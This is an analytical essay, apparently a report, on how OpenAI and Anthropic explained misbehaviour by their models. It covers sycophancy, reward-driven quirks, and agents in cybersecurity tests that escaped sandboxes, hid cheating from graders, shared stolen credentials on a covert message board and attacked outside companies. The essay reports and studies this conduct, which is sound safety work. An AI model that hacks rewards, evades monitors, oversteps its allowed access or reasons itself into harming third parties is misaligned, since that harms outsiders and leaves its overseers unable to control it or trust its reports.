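Independent benchmarks don't fill this gap, because they give figures for GPT-4o without comparing the versions before and after the rollback. How sycophantic GPT-4o appears relative to other models also depends on the kind of sycophancy tested. *SycEval* tested three models on maths and medical questions and found sycophantic behaviour in 56.71 per cent of GPT-4o's cases, the lowest rate of the three. Across all three models, most of this behaviour was changing to a correct answer, and only 14.66 per cent of cases involved changing to a wrong one. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes telling people they are morally right when they aren't, GPT-4o had some of the highest rates, VentureBeat reported.

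Outside tests support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was an improvement, though a smaller one than the company's percentages suggest. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in long conversations, found that ChatGPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more than ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit also repeated an earlier benchmark through the API. The results for GPT-4o were roughly the same in October as in August, but those for GPT-5 had completely reversed, so a score for GPT-5 can go out of date within two months.

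More recent studies suggest that sycophancy remains a problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that all the models it compared gave more considerations for a user's view than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the middle of a group of current models and found that models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than workplace ones. In the same study, a version of Grok 4.20 scored moderate to high for sycophancy, although it had done well on xAI's own, narrower test.

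### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to change how it tests updates and decides whether to launch them. Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others.

| Promise | What OpenAI has shown since |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | It published offline and live results for GPT-5 in August 2025. |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | It added tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025. |
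| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | It published a sycophancy score for GPT-5, but no threshold that would have stopped the release. |
| Give more weight to testers' impressions | This happens inside the company, and outsiders can't easily check it. |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test | It promised this only "in some cases", so a launch without one breaks no promise. |
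| Explain updates and their known limitations | It published measurements of an October update, more than three weeks after deploying it. |

The October update is the best evidence that the work continued. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The company reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. OpenAI also revised the Model Spec to make explicit that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

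The promise about blocking launches matters most because the April failure came from OpenAI's decision to overrule a warning from its own experts, as well as from a gap in the tests. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback, without giving details. It also wrote that it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, although HH had done well on that measure.

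Commercial pressure has not eased either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal and still block a flattering model, but OpenAI will have to weigh it against the next warning from the Model Behavior team.

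### The goblins

OpenAI's first post also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. One it later introduced, "Nerdy", caused a much sillier problem. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins.

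By those figures, goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. The Nerdy system prompt called for "playful use of language", which explained part of the difference. But it couldn't explain the third of goblin mentions that appeared in other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, though 16 out of 21 would give that percentage.

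OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. This is consistent with mentions being heavily concentrated in Nerdy answers. If mentions rose from 10 to 40 per thousand answers with the prompt, and from 0.1 to 0.4 without it, both rates would have quadrupled, and the rate with the prompt would still be a hundred times as high.

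OpenAI trains later models on some of its earlier models' answers, so the next model can learn a rewarded quirk and the habit could grow stronger. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in this data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The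 Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

The instruction banning goblins in Codex is a surface patch, and a reasonable one, since retraining a large model to remove goblins would be excessive. OpenAI also explained that the cause lay in training. xAI gave no such explanation when it told Grok 4 to form its own opinions and promised to fix the model. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the ban, so anyone can compare the same weights with and without the patch. Few developers make that comparison so easy, perhaps because most faults are more harmful than this one.

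The case also shows why a developer may still need to edit a prompt after finding and removing the cause of a problem in training. While engineers investigate one model, the next may already be training on its output.

### Style or alignment

Flattery, like the goblins, might be considered a matter of style. OpenAI referred to "changes in tone or style" when it discussed what its tests might miss. Jang said that some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-rich GPT-4o, especially for brainstorming. Some experimental evidence also supports a relaxed view of sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, chatbots made more sycophantic than any model on the market did not polarise people's choices. Sinan Aral's group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is running its own experiments because it doubts that the verdict against sycophancy is complete.

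OpenAI described problems that went well beyond tone, however. It wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It said this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and that it had realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The experiment on choices doesn't rule out such harm, because its results describe participants as a whole. Flattery could be dangerous for some users even if it left almost everyone's decisions unchanged, and OpenAI was partly concerned about a small minority. After GPT-5's release, the company estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

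Whether a behaviour is harmful is a separate question from whether the developer intended it. OpenAI had written that its models should not be sycophantic, but then trained one that was. Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". "Goals" may be too strong a word for a habit of praising people, but the model did behave differently from how OpenAI wanted. By the same standard, the goblins were also an alignment failure, though a trivial one. In both cases, training with a reward produced behaviour that the designers had not intended, and OpenAI found out about it from users.

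## OpenAI's account of misaligned agents in 2026

OpenAI found that rewards in training had taught GPT-4o to flatter and later models to mention goblins. In a far more serious incident in July 2026, its agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass. OpenAI again attributed the behavior to training. One of the models involved was a GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI had published claims about GPT-5.6's behavior and capabilities two days before the agents compromised Hugging Face.

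### Two claims about GPT-5.6

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 system card as a preview on 26 June and in full on 9 July. In the first of the six points it calls the most important, OpenAI makes one claim about ability and one about disposition. Sol and Terra can find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing they "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". As a coding agent, GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still at low absolute rates.

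OpenAI deserves credit for volunteering a comparison that favours its older model. That comparison is specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike OpenAI's description of the rate as "low", for which it set no upper limit.

To compare Sol with GPT-5.5, OpenAI had both models continue the same internal coding sessions, much as it had continued ChatGPT conversations for its harassment forecast. Because real commands would change files, another model simulated their results, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the original session. A monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff's actual use of Sol.

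In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed their active processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, it searched hidden caches for login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. OpenAI suspected that Sol acted this way partly because it was more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, which let it work longest on a problem.

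Outside tests of Sol gave mixed results. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, detected so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its result a robust measure of the model's abilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, however, Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples, compared with 15 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. The institute also reported that on one impossible task, Sol ran code on an external service and set off a security alert.

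### What the attack tests covered

A good deal of evidence supported the claim about attacks. OpenAI ran Sol for days against widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and partly developed exploits for some of them, but never completed one. Irregular, a security company, tested Sol on 197 challenges involving current commercial software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of them, but none of the nine in the hardest category.

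Sol did better against simulated company networks. It completed a 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts in the UK institute's tests. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small companies with weak security, provided it already had access to the network and someone had told it to attack. The institute also noted that real networks are larger and more complicated.

These were reasonable tests of one model working on a target its testers had chosen. In July, Sol could build on a stronger model's discoveries and exchange notes with many other agents. As OpenAI describes the tests, none included either condition.

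### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It kept the agents in an isolated sandbox. It also switched off the classifiers that block such work for customers, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it as a message board, and from 8 July they exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet.

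According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. They found users' credentials already exposed online and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

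Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. It disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its customers' data.

Three models appear in OpenAI's account, and they did very different things.

| Model | Status | What its agents did |
|---|---|---|
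| Internal research model | Never intended for release | Carried out the main sequence of the intrusion, from gaining internet access to taking private data and code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Released | Created a repository with exposed credentials, ran code on one production worker, copied rows from a private dataset, read protected rows from another, and used the message board |
| Another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra | Not intended for release | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind |

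The research model was comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a few staff used it.

In an update to *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, OpenAI explained that the model it had first called "pre-release" was an internal prototype, and added that no model "planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement is consistent with Sol's involvement, which OpenAI had disclosed from the start, because Sol was already on the market. But a customer who read only the update could conclude that no OpenAI product had been involved.

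The version of Sol that took part ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards, unlike the product that customers use. OpenAI writes that research workloads often lack production safeguards "such as safety classifiers and model training", so it is unclear whether the weights were identical to the released ones.

### What the intrusion did to the two claims

During a cybersecurity test, a Sol agent ran code on another company's production system, and OpenAI now describes the environments its agents attacked as "hardened". That comes close to what OpenAI said in the card Sol could not do. But OpenAI reports no case in which Sol carried out the whole attack alone, so its narrow claim still holds. The agent that ran the code reproduced a technique other agents had already worked out, and Hugging Face's systems denied it access when it tried to get further. Another Sol agent used a credential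 from the message board.

The results of testing Sol by itself still stand, but they are less useful than they were. A company that wants to know whether Sol could help to break into its network needs to know what Sol can do with other agents' discoveries, which those tests don't measure. In safety-case terms, the intrusion is a defeater for any inference from the results to broader reassurance.

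The claim about disposition held up better, since OpenAI had warned of this tendency. But that claim was about coding sessions, where the model is given instructions and ordinary work. It implies little about how often Sol would overstep when it had a very long time to attempt a hacking task it couldn't solve.

The card also says that OpenAI had not observed Sol misbehaving at severity level 4, which it reserved for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. This statement is more open to challenge. In July, Sol's agents joined a message board on which agents shared stolen credentials over several days. Whether that counts as a misaligned plan is debatable, because the agents were coordinating to finish tasks that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI's technical report does not rate the intrusion on the severity scale, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI would put it at level 4.

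### How training rewarded the behaviour

OpenAI published its diagnosis on 26 August, after reviewing the reasoning, actions and outputs from past training and test runs. It described four patterns of behaviour and found that, in three of them, training had reinforced what the agents later did.

One is reward hacking. In a training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Some agents also tampered with their outputs or message logs to hide the cheating from the automated grader. Agents had an incentive to do this in ExploitGym, where a solution counts only if a second model judges that the agent used the intended flaw.

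Agents also learned to probe their surroundings when the expected tools were missing or broken. One had to set a particular time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do so. It explored the system, discovered that its browser had unrestricted privileges, and used them to change the post. Training rewarded this too, and in one of the runs that produced the internal research model, out-of-bounds probing became more frequent as training went on.

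The message board had a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool began leaving notes in shared infrastructure, and agents that found the notes inferred that others were present. During the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

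The remaining pattern is persistence, which OpenAI wants and trains for. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, even though 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

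The association is striking, but it doesn't establish why the agents went to the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the longer they were allowed to work, and an agent presumably works longest on a task it can't solve. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks after the same amount of work would help separate the two explanations. OpenAI could remove impossible tasks from a benchmark if they are the cause, or give agents less time if long working time is. Neither remedy would help much in ordinary use, where people set impossible tasks by accident and leave agents running overnight.

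### A rare event or a regular one

OpenAI calls the intrusion an "outlier scenario" that could happen only when impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. That may be a fair description of the break-in at another company, but the behaviour behind it was much more common. According to OpenAI's own chronology, that behaviour developed for weeks in work unrelated to hacking.

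On 8 May, an agent in training was asked to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It couldn't reach them, so it tried to exploit the package server to get online. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note on the server asking others to upload it. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and some disallowed internet access.

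The warnings continued while OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI publishes the preview card. Agents in an ExploitGym run obtain administrator access to the package server. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the run, but on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it. |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents makes the server unavailable. |
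| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds signs of the compromise, takes the server offline and rebuilds it with some of the flaws blocked. |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume. |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the full card. An internal agent breaks out of its sandbox and reaches the internet. |

OpenAI does not say that a GPT-5.6 agent was involved in the events before 8 July, so the card's claims about GPT-5.6 may have been accurate given the evidence its writers had. But the company had recent evidence that another of its models, similar in size, was attacking infrastructure to finish its work. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

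The pre-release simulation would probably not have revealed this behaviour, because a simulated server has no undiscovered flaws of its own and no other agents leave notes on it. OpenAI had also searched Sol's simulated ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none, but chats with a single user were unlikely to show agents conspiring with each other.

METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the attack seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal the answers. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Keeping answers off the internet would remove the temptation that OpenAI describes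 but not the one that METR describes. Both accounts are compatible with agents that had learned to pursue a good score by any available route. OpenAI drew on the outside assessment in its own analysis, so agreement between the two accounts is not independent confirmation.

### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. It ran the test with the light, generic system prompts it uses for research models, and again with a production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the production setup. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It refers to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another.

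This is good evidence that safeguards added at deployment help. OpenAI's prompts for Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds, and the result suggests that its products are much less likely to behave as the agents did in July. OpenAI also tested "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions. It applied this check to some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

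The comparison is not similarly reassuring about the model's weights, just as a working confirmation box would not be reassuring about Heron's. The test with the light prompt comes closer to measuring the trained disposition, and in that test the model compromised infrastructure at least a hundred times as often.

OpenAI published the ratio between the two rates but neither rate. A hundredfold cut from 50 per cent would leave one run in 200, which is far too many for a product that runs millions of tasks. The same cut from 0.5 per cent would leave one in 20,000. OpenAI must have both rates, and outsiders would learn more about the model from the higher one than from anything else in the report. Knowing which model was tested would also help.

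Since OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, the result doesn't show which change caused the improvement. If it was the prompt, the model at least responds to a clear instruction to respect boundaries, though it is still worrying that it had to be told not to break into other companies' systems. If it was the harness, the model may have been just as willing to break in but had fewer means to do so.

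The choice of tasks also limits how far the figure applies to customers. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged ExploitGym work as unsafe, so a standard customer should rarely get through such a task. The prompt and harness matter most for work the classifiers let through, such as an ordinary coding job with a missing file. A test on impossible versions of those jobs would show more about daily use.

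Some people use OpenAI's models without the production prompt, including the company's own researchers, whose tests led to the incident, and software developers who write their own prompts. A developer's prompt could have the opposite effect from the production prompt, for instance by stressing persistence.

### Whether OpenAI amended the card

On 25 August, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, both claims in the online card still read as they had on 9 July, though OpenAI had edited other parts. A note dated 27 June corrects some plots, and one dated 3 August adds results from an automated attack system. The technical report came out a day after that version of the card, so the unchanged wording doesn't show what OpenAI did with the card once its diagnosis was public.

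OpenAI had an earlier opportunity on 6 August, when it released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. A separate card, *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), kept July's risk ratings, including "High" in cybersecurity, one step below the top rating of "Critical". It covers disallowed content, health, factual errors and other subjects, but has no section on alignment like the one in the July card. OpenAI ran its safety tests on the new versions at their lowest reasoning settings, because most ChatGPT use happens there, although the overreach it reported in July was associated with the highest settings.

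The update also left the July versions in place in Codex and ChatGPT Work, where overreach matters most because the models act as agents. Someone who used Sol to edit code in mid-August was therefore still relying on the July card, including a claim about overreach that OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew in the August card.

OpenAI could have made a short amendment to the card, leaving its test results unchanged and adding that, in July, Sol agents with reduced safeguards had taken part in an attack on another company's production systems, using techniques shared by other agents. Readers would then have known what the tests of Sol by itself had left out.

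### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI took its most drastic measures with the internal research model, ending all training and use of the model and its derivatives and moving the weights into restricted storage. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that the model's whole family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. This was easier than withdrawing Sol would have been, because the research model had no customers.

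OpenAI also paused some aspects of training for two weeks, Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. A pause does not by itself change a model's weights, but it gives engineers time to change what training will reward when it resumes.

Much of the rest of the plan concerns containment. OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment, restricted internet access and required stronger isolation for risky workloads. It wants several independent barriers around each test because it assumes a capable agent will get through any one of them. These measures would protect outsiders regardless of the agents' dispositions.

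OpenAI is also extending the monitors that read models' reasoning, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

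That estimate is encouraging, but a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and staff let the run continue. The 30-minute rule may therefore help more than the monitors, because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure.

OpenAI's training plans would change the models' weights. Early in training, it is adding more examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties. During reinforcement learning, it will use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour across more kinds of task, and set severity thresholds at which staff must intervene. It also plans to train and test models in groups, so that they learn to resist messages from unverified sources.

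These plans match the causes that OpenAI named, much as its use of sycophancy scores in training GPT-5 matched its diagnosis of GPT-4o. But the technical report includes no results from a model trained this way. The most convincing result would be a low rate of compromised infrastructure on the new test with only the light prompt.

OpenAI plans to run alignment tests throughout a model's life, including on models that it uses internally and never releases. It will also add tests for unauthorised actions and failures to respect boundaries. More than the rest of its response, these plans suggest that OpenAI had less evidence than it would have liked when it described its earlier models.

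### Misalignment as an engineering problem

OpenAI's account can be criticized for treating a worrying disposition as a routine defect. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem found in all current frontier language models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. It says it aims to make them less common and to catch the rest. In a post about separate incidents at two outside testers, OpenAI writes that test configurations and controls, combined with more capable models, "allowed for model activity to extend beyond their intended testing boundaries", which does not make clear that a model did something wrong.

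OpenAI has also used much stronger language. Three days after the disclosure, as other AI executives pressed for details, a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and "an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The technical report has a chapter on alignment and links the agents' conduct to specific rewards in training. These publications suggest that OpenAI was not trying to blame the incident on a misconfigured server.

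An engineering approach has considerable advantages. A barrier designed for the worst case works even if nobody ever understands the model's motives, and OpenAI could build one within days. OpenAI's account of the rewards is useful because it describes an ordinary problem that engineers can work on. They can look for broken or impossible training tasks and repair them.

The weak point is patching hacks one by one. OpenAI was already doing this when cheating and probing rose in the training runs behind the research model. Patching removes only the hacks that someone detects, so models may still be rewarded for the rest. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new reward models judge an agent partly by its written reasoning. If they do, training could also teach agents to stop mentioning their intentions there.

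The July card contains some early signs of that danger. In one of the UK institute's tests, Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it anticipated. In its reasoning, it often described its strategy as cheating, but it played this down or left it out in its message to the user. The institute found that monitors with access to the reasoning remained effective. OpenAI's investigators depended on the same openness in July, when the agents were, in the company's words, "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the graders.

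## One kind of test failure at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. On 30 July 2026, it reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth case. Meta and Google disclosed similar intrusions in August and September. A configuration error had left the internet connection open in Anthropic's tests, so Claude did not have to break out of a sealed environment as OpenAI's agents had.

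In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test rather than the model. Its later experiments suggest that the models' own tendencies contributed.

### Four intrusions

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. Claude was told in each prompt that it had no internet access, and none of the prompts listed the systems it was allowed to attack. In its July post, Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. That partner was Irregular, which built all four tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

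The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September.

| Model | Release status | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Test version of a model released later | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to end the test, then took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data |
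| Claude Opus 4.7 | Released | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the worst, took users' data and deleted an account |
| Internal research model | Not released | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into another organisation's system nearby |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released to selected organisations | Published a malicious package in a public software library and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 machines that installed it |

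Fable 5, which Anthropic offers to the general public, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stricter safeguards. In the tests, all the models ran without the cyber safeguards that released products have.

The Mythos 5 incident could have been much worse. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to inspect them, and the library removed the package within an hour. The harm was not limited by any caution from the model, which treated the vendors' scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

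Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark, a released model, among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls. If one testing partner had served Anthropic, Meta and Google, a single mistake could explain how all three companies' models got online, but not why the models attacked systems outside the exercise once online. Closing the connection fully fixes the unintended access, but to learn about the model, a developer has to rerun the test after making the model's real situation clear to it. Anthropic did this and revised its account based on the results.

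### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. On this view, Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the simulation. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, similarly told ITPro that the incidents revealed "a clear design fault", since models can only reach the internet if people give them the means. This view has considerable merit, because Anthropic had told Claude something false and Opus 4.7's fictional target shared a name with a real company.

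But a false briefing explains only why a model starts with the wrong belief, not why it keeps that belief for hours as contrary evidence accumulates. On 24 August, Anthropic gave a less innocent account in a letter to Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress. According to the passages that Casar (2026) quoted in his reply, Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then "convinced itself" that it was still in a simulation.

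A week later, Anthropic named two alignment faults alongside the operational security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In the September assessment, it called them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and withdrew the July interpretation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

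Few revised claims are as clear as this one. Anthropic identified the earlier statement and said what was wrong with it. It explained that the mistake arose because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and reading the models' written reasoning was the quickest way to interpret them.

More importantly for customers, Anthropic also conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment of this severity was present. Its system cards had described milder forms of both faults. Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical, and an older model, Mythos Preview, had gone to reckless lengths to search for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore stands by its earlier account of the kinds of misalignment in its models but has revised its view of how severe they can be.

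That position is defensible, but it slightly overstates the cards' predictive value. Someone who read about the price-fixing could have predicted that a Claude model would again rationalize what it was inclined to do, but would have had no reason to expect it to attack a real company.

### Rerunning the Mythos 5 transcript

Anthropic tested its July interpretation largely by restarting Mythos 5 partway through its transcript. Other models simulated the results of its commands in the longer reruns and graded its actions.

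Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. It showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this in about 1 per cent of cases. It had described the results as part of the simulation in 72 per cent, and in the rest it had not addressed whether the system was real.

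The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that nobody asked the model during the incident. But a model that was merely inattentive would have said nothing, and Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer without being asked.

The strongest evidence against the July reading came from changing the clues. In reruns, just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, Anthropic added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it kept acting outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of reruns, with or without the new signs. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

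The belief did matter, however. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The model seems to have stopped only when the host was certain to be real, but a serious chance that it was real should have been enough.

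The model's most recent steps also affected whether it stopped. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

Anthropic also interrupted the transcript to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged that it might be in up to 88 per cent of answers. By the time it published the package, the rate was near zero. Across the transcript, telling the model that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read raised the rate from 13 to 27 per cent. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model usually retreated from the admission, and it stopped or scaled back in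 only 7 per cent of cases.

These answers vary a lot with the question's wording, so they are weak evidence of what the model believed. They are better evidence that its stated confidence depended on things other than the facts, such as who would read the answer.

Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity with two tools. One turns the activity into a written description, and the other measures how closely it resembles the activity that normally precedes a particular word. Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of them the written description contained a sign that the environment was real. Activity associated with words like "probably" was also slightly more common than in a comparison sample. Both results hint that the model had unspoken doubts, but the written descriptions can contain false details, and Anthropic treats the evidence as weak. Anthropic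 found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### Different faults in the other models

The internal research model considered more seriously whether its environment was real. It ran tests and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66 per cent of its evidence to be signs of the real internet, while the model had judged only 31 per cent that way in its reasoning at the time. It was therefore biased too, but it admitted at least some bias every time Anthropic asked.

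The model also stopped when Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, it ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to end its test, but the command didn't work. A working exit might have prevented the intrusion in both cases, whatever the model's other faults, so part of the operational explanation still holds.

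When asked, Opus 4.7 said in 89 per cent of answers that the target company was real, and in 75 per cent it also said that it had permission to be there. It continued in 67 per cent of reruns that included a record of the company's long history, compared with 69 per cent without the record. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, where it continued mostly to read pages and data, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

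Training a model to recognise real systems might have helped Mythos 5, but it would not have helped Opus 4.7, which already recognised them and needed to check who had authorised the attack.

### Simulated tests of newer models

A handful of transcripts is too few to measure how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The rate was 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

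Another set of simulations tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox during ordinary software work. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it reported results from what appears to be a different sandbox test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That test covered more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files placed outside it.

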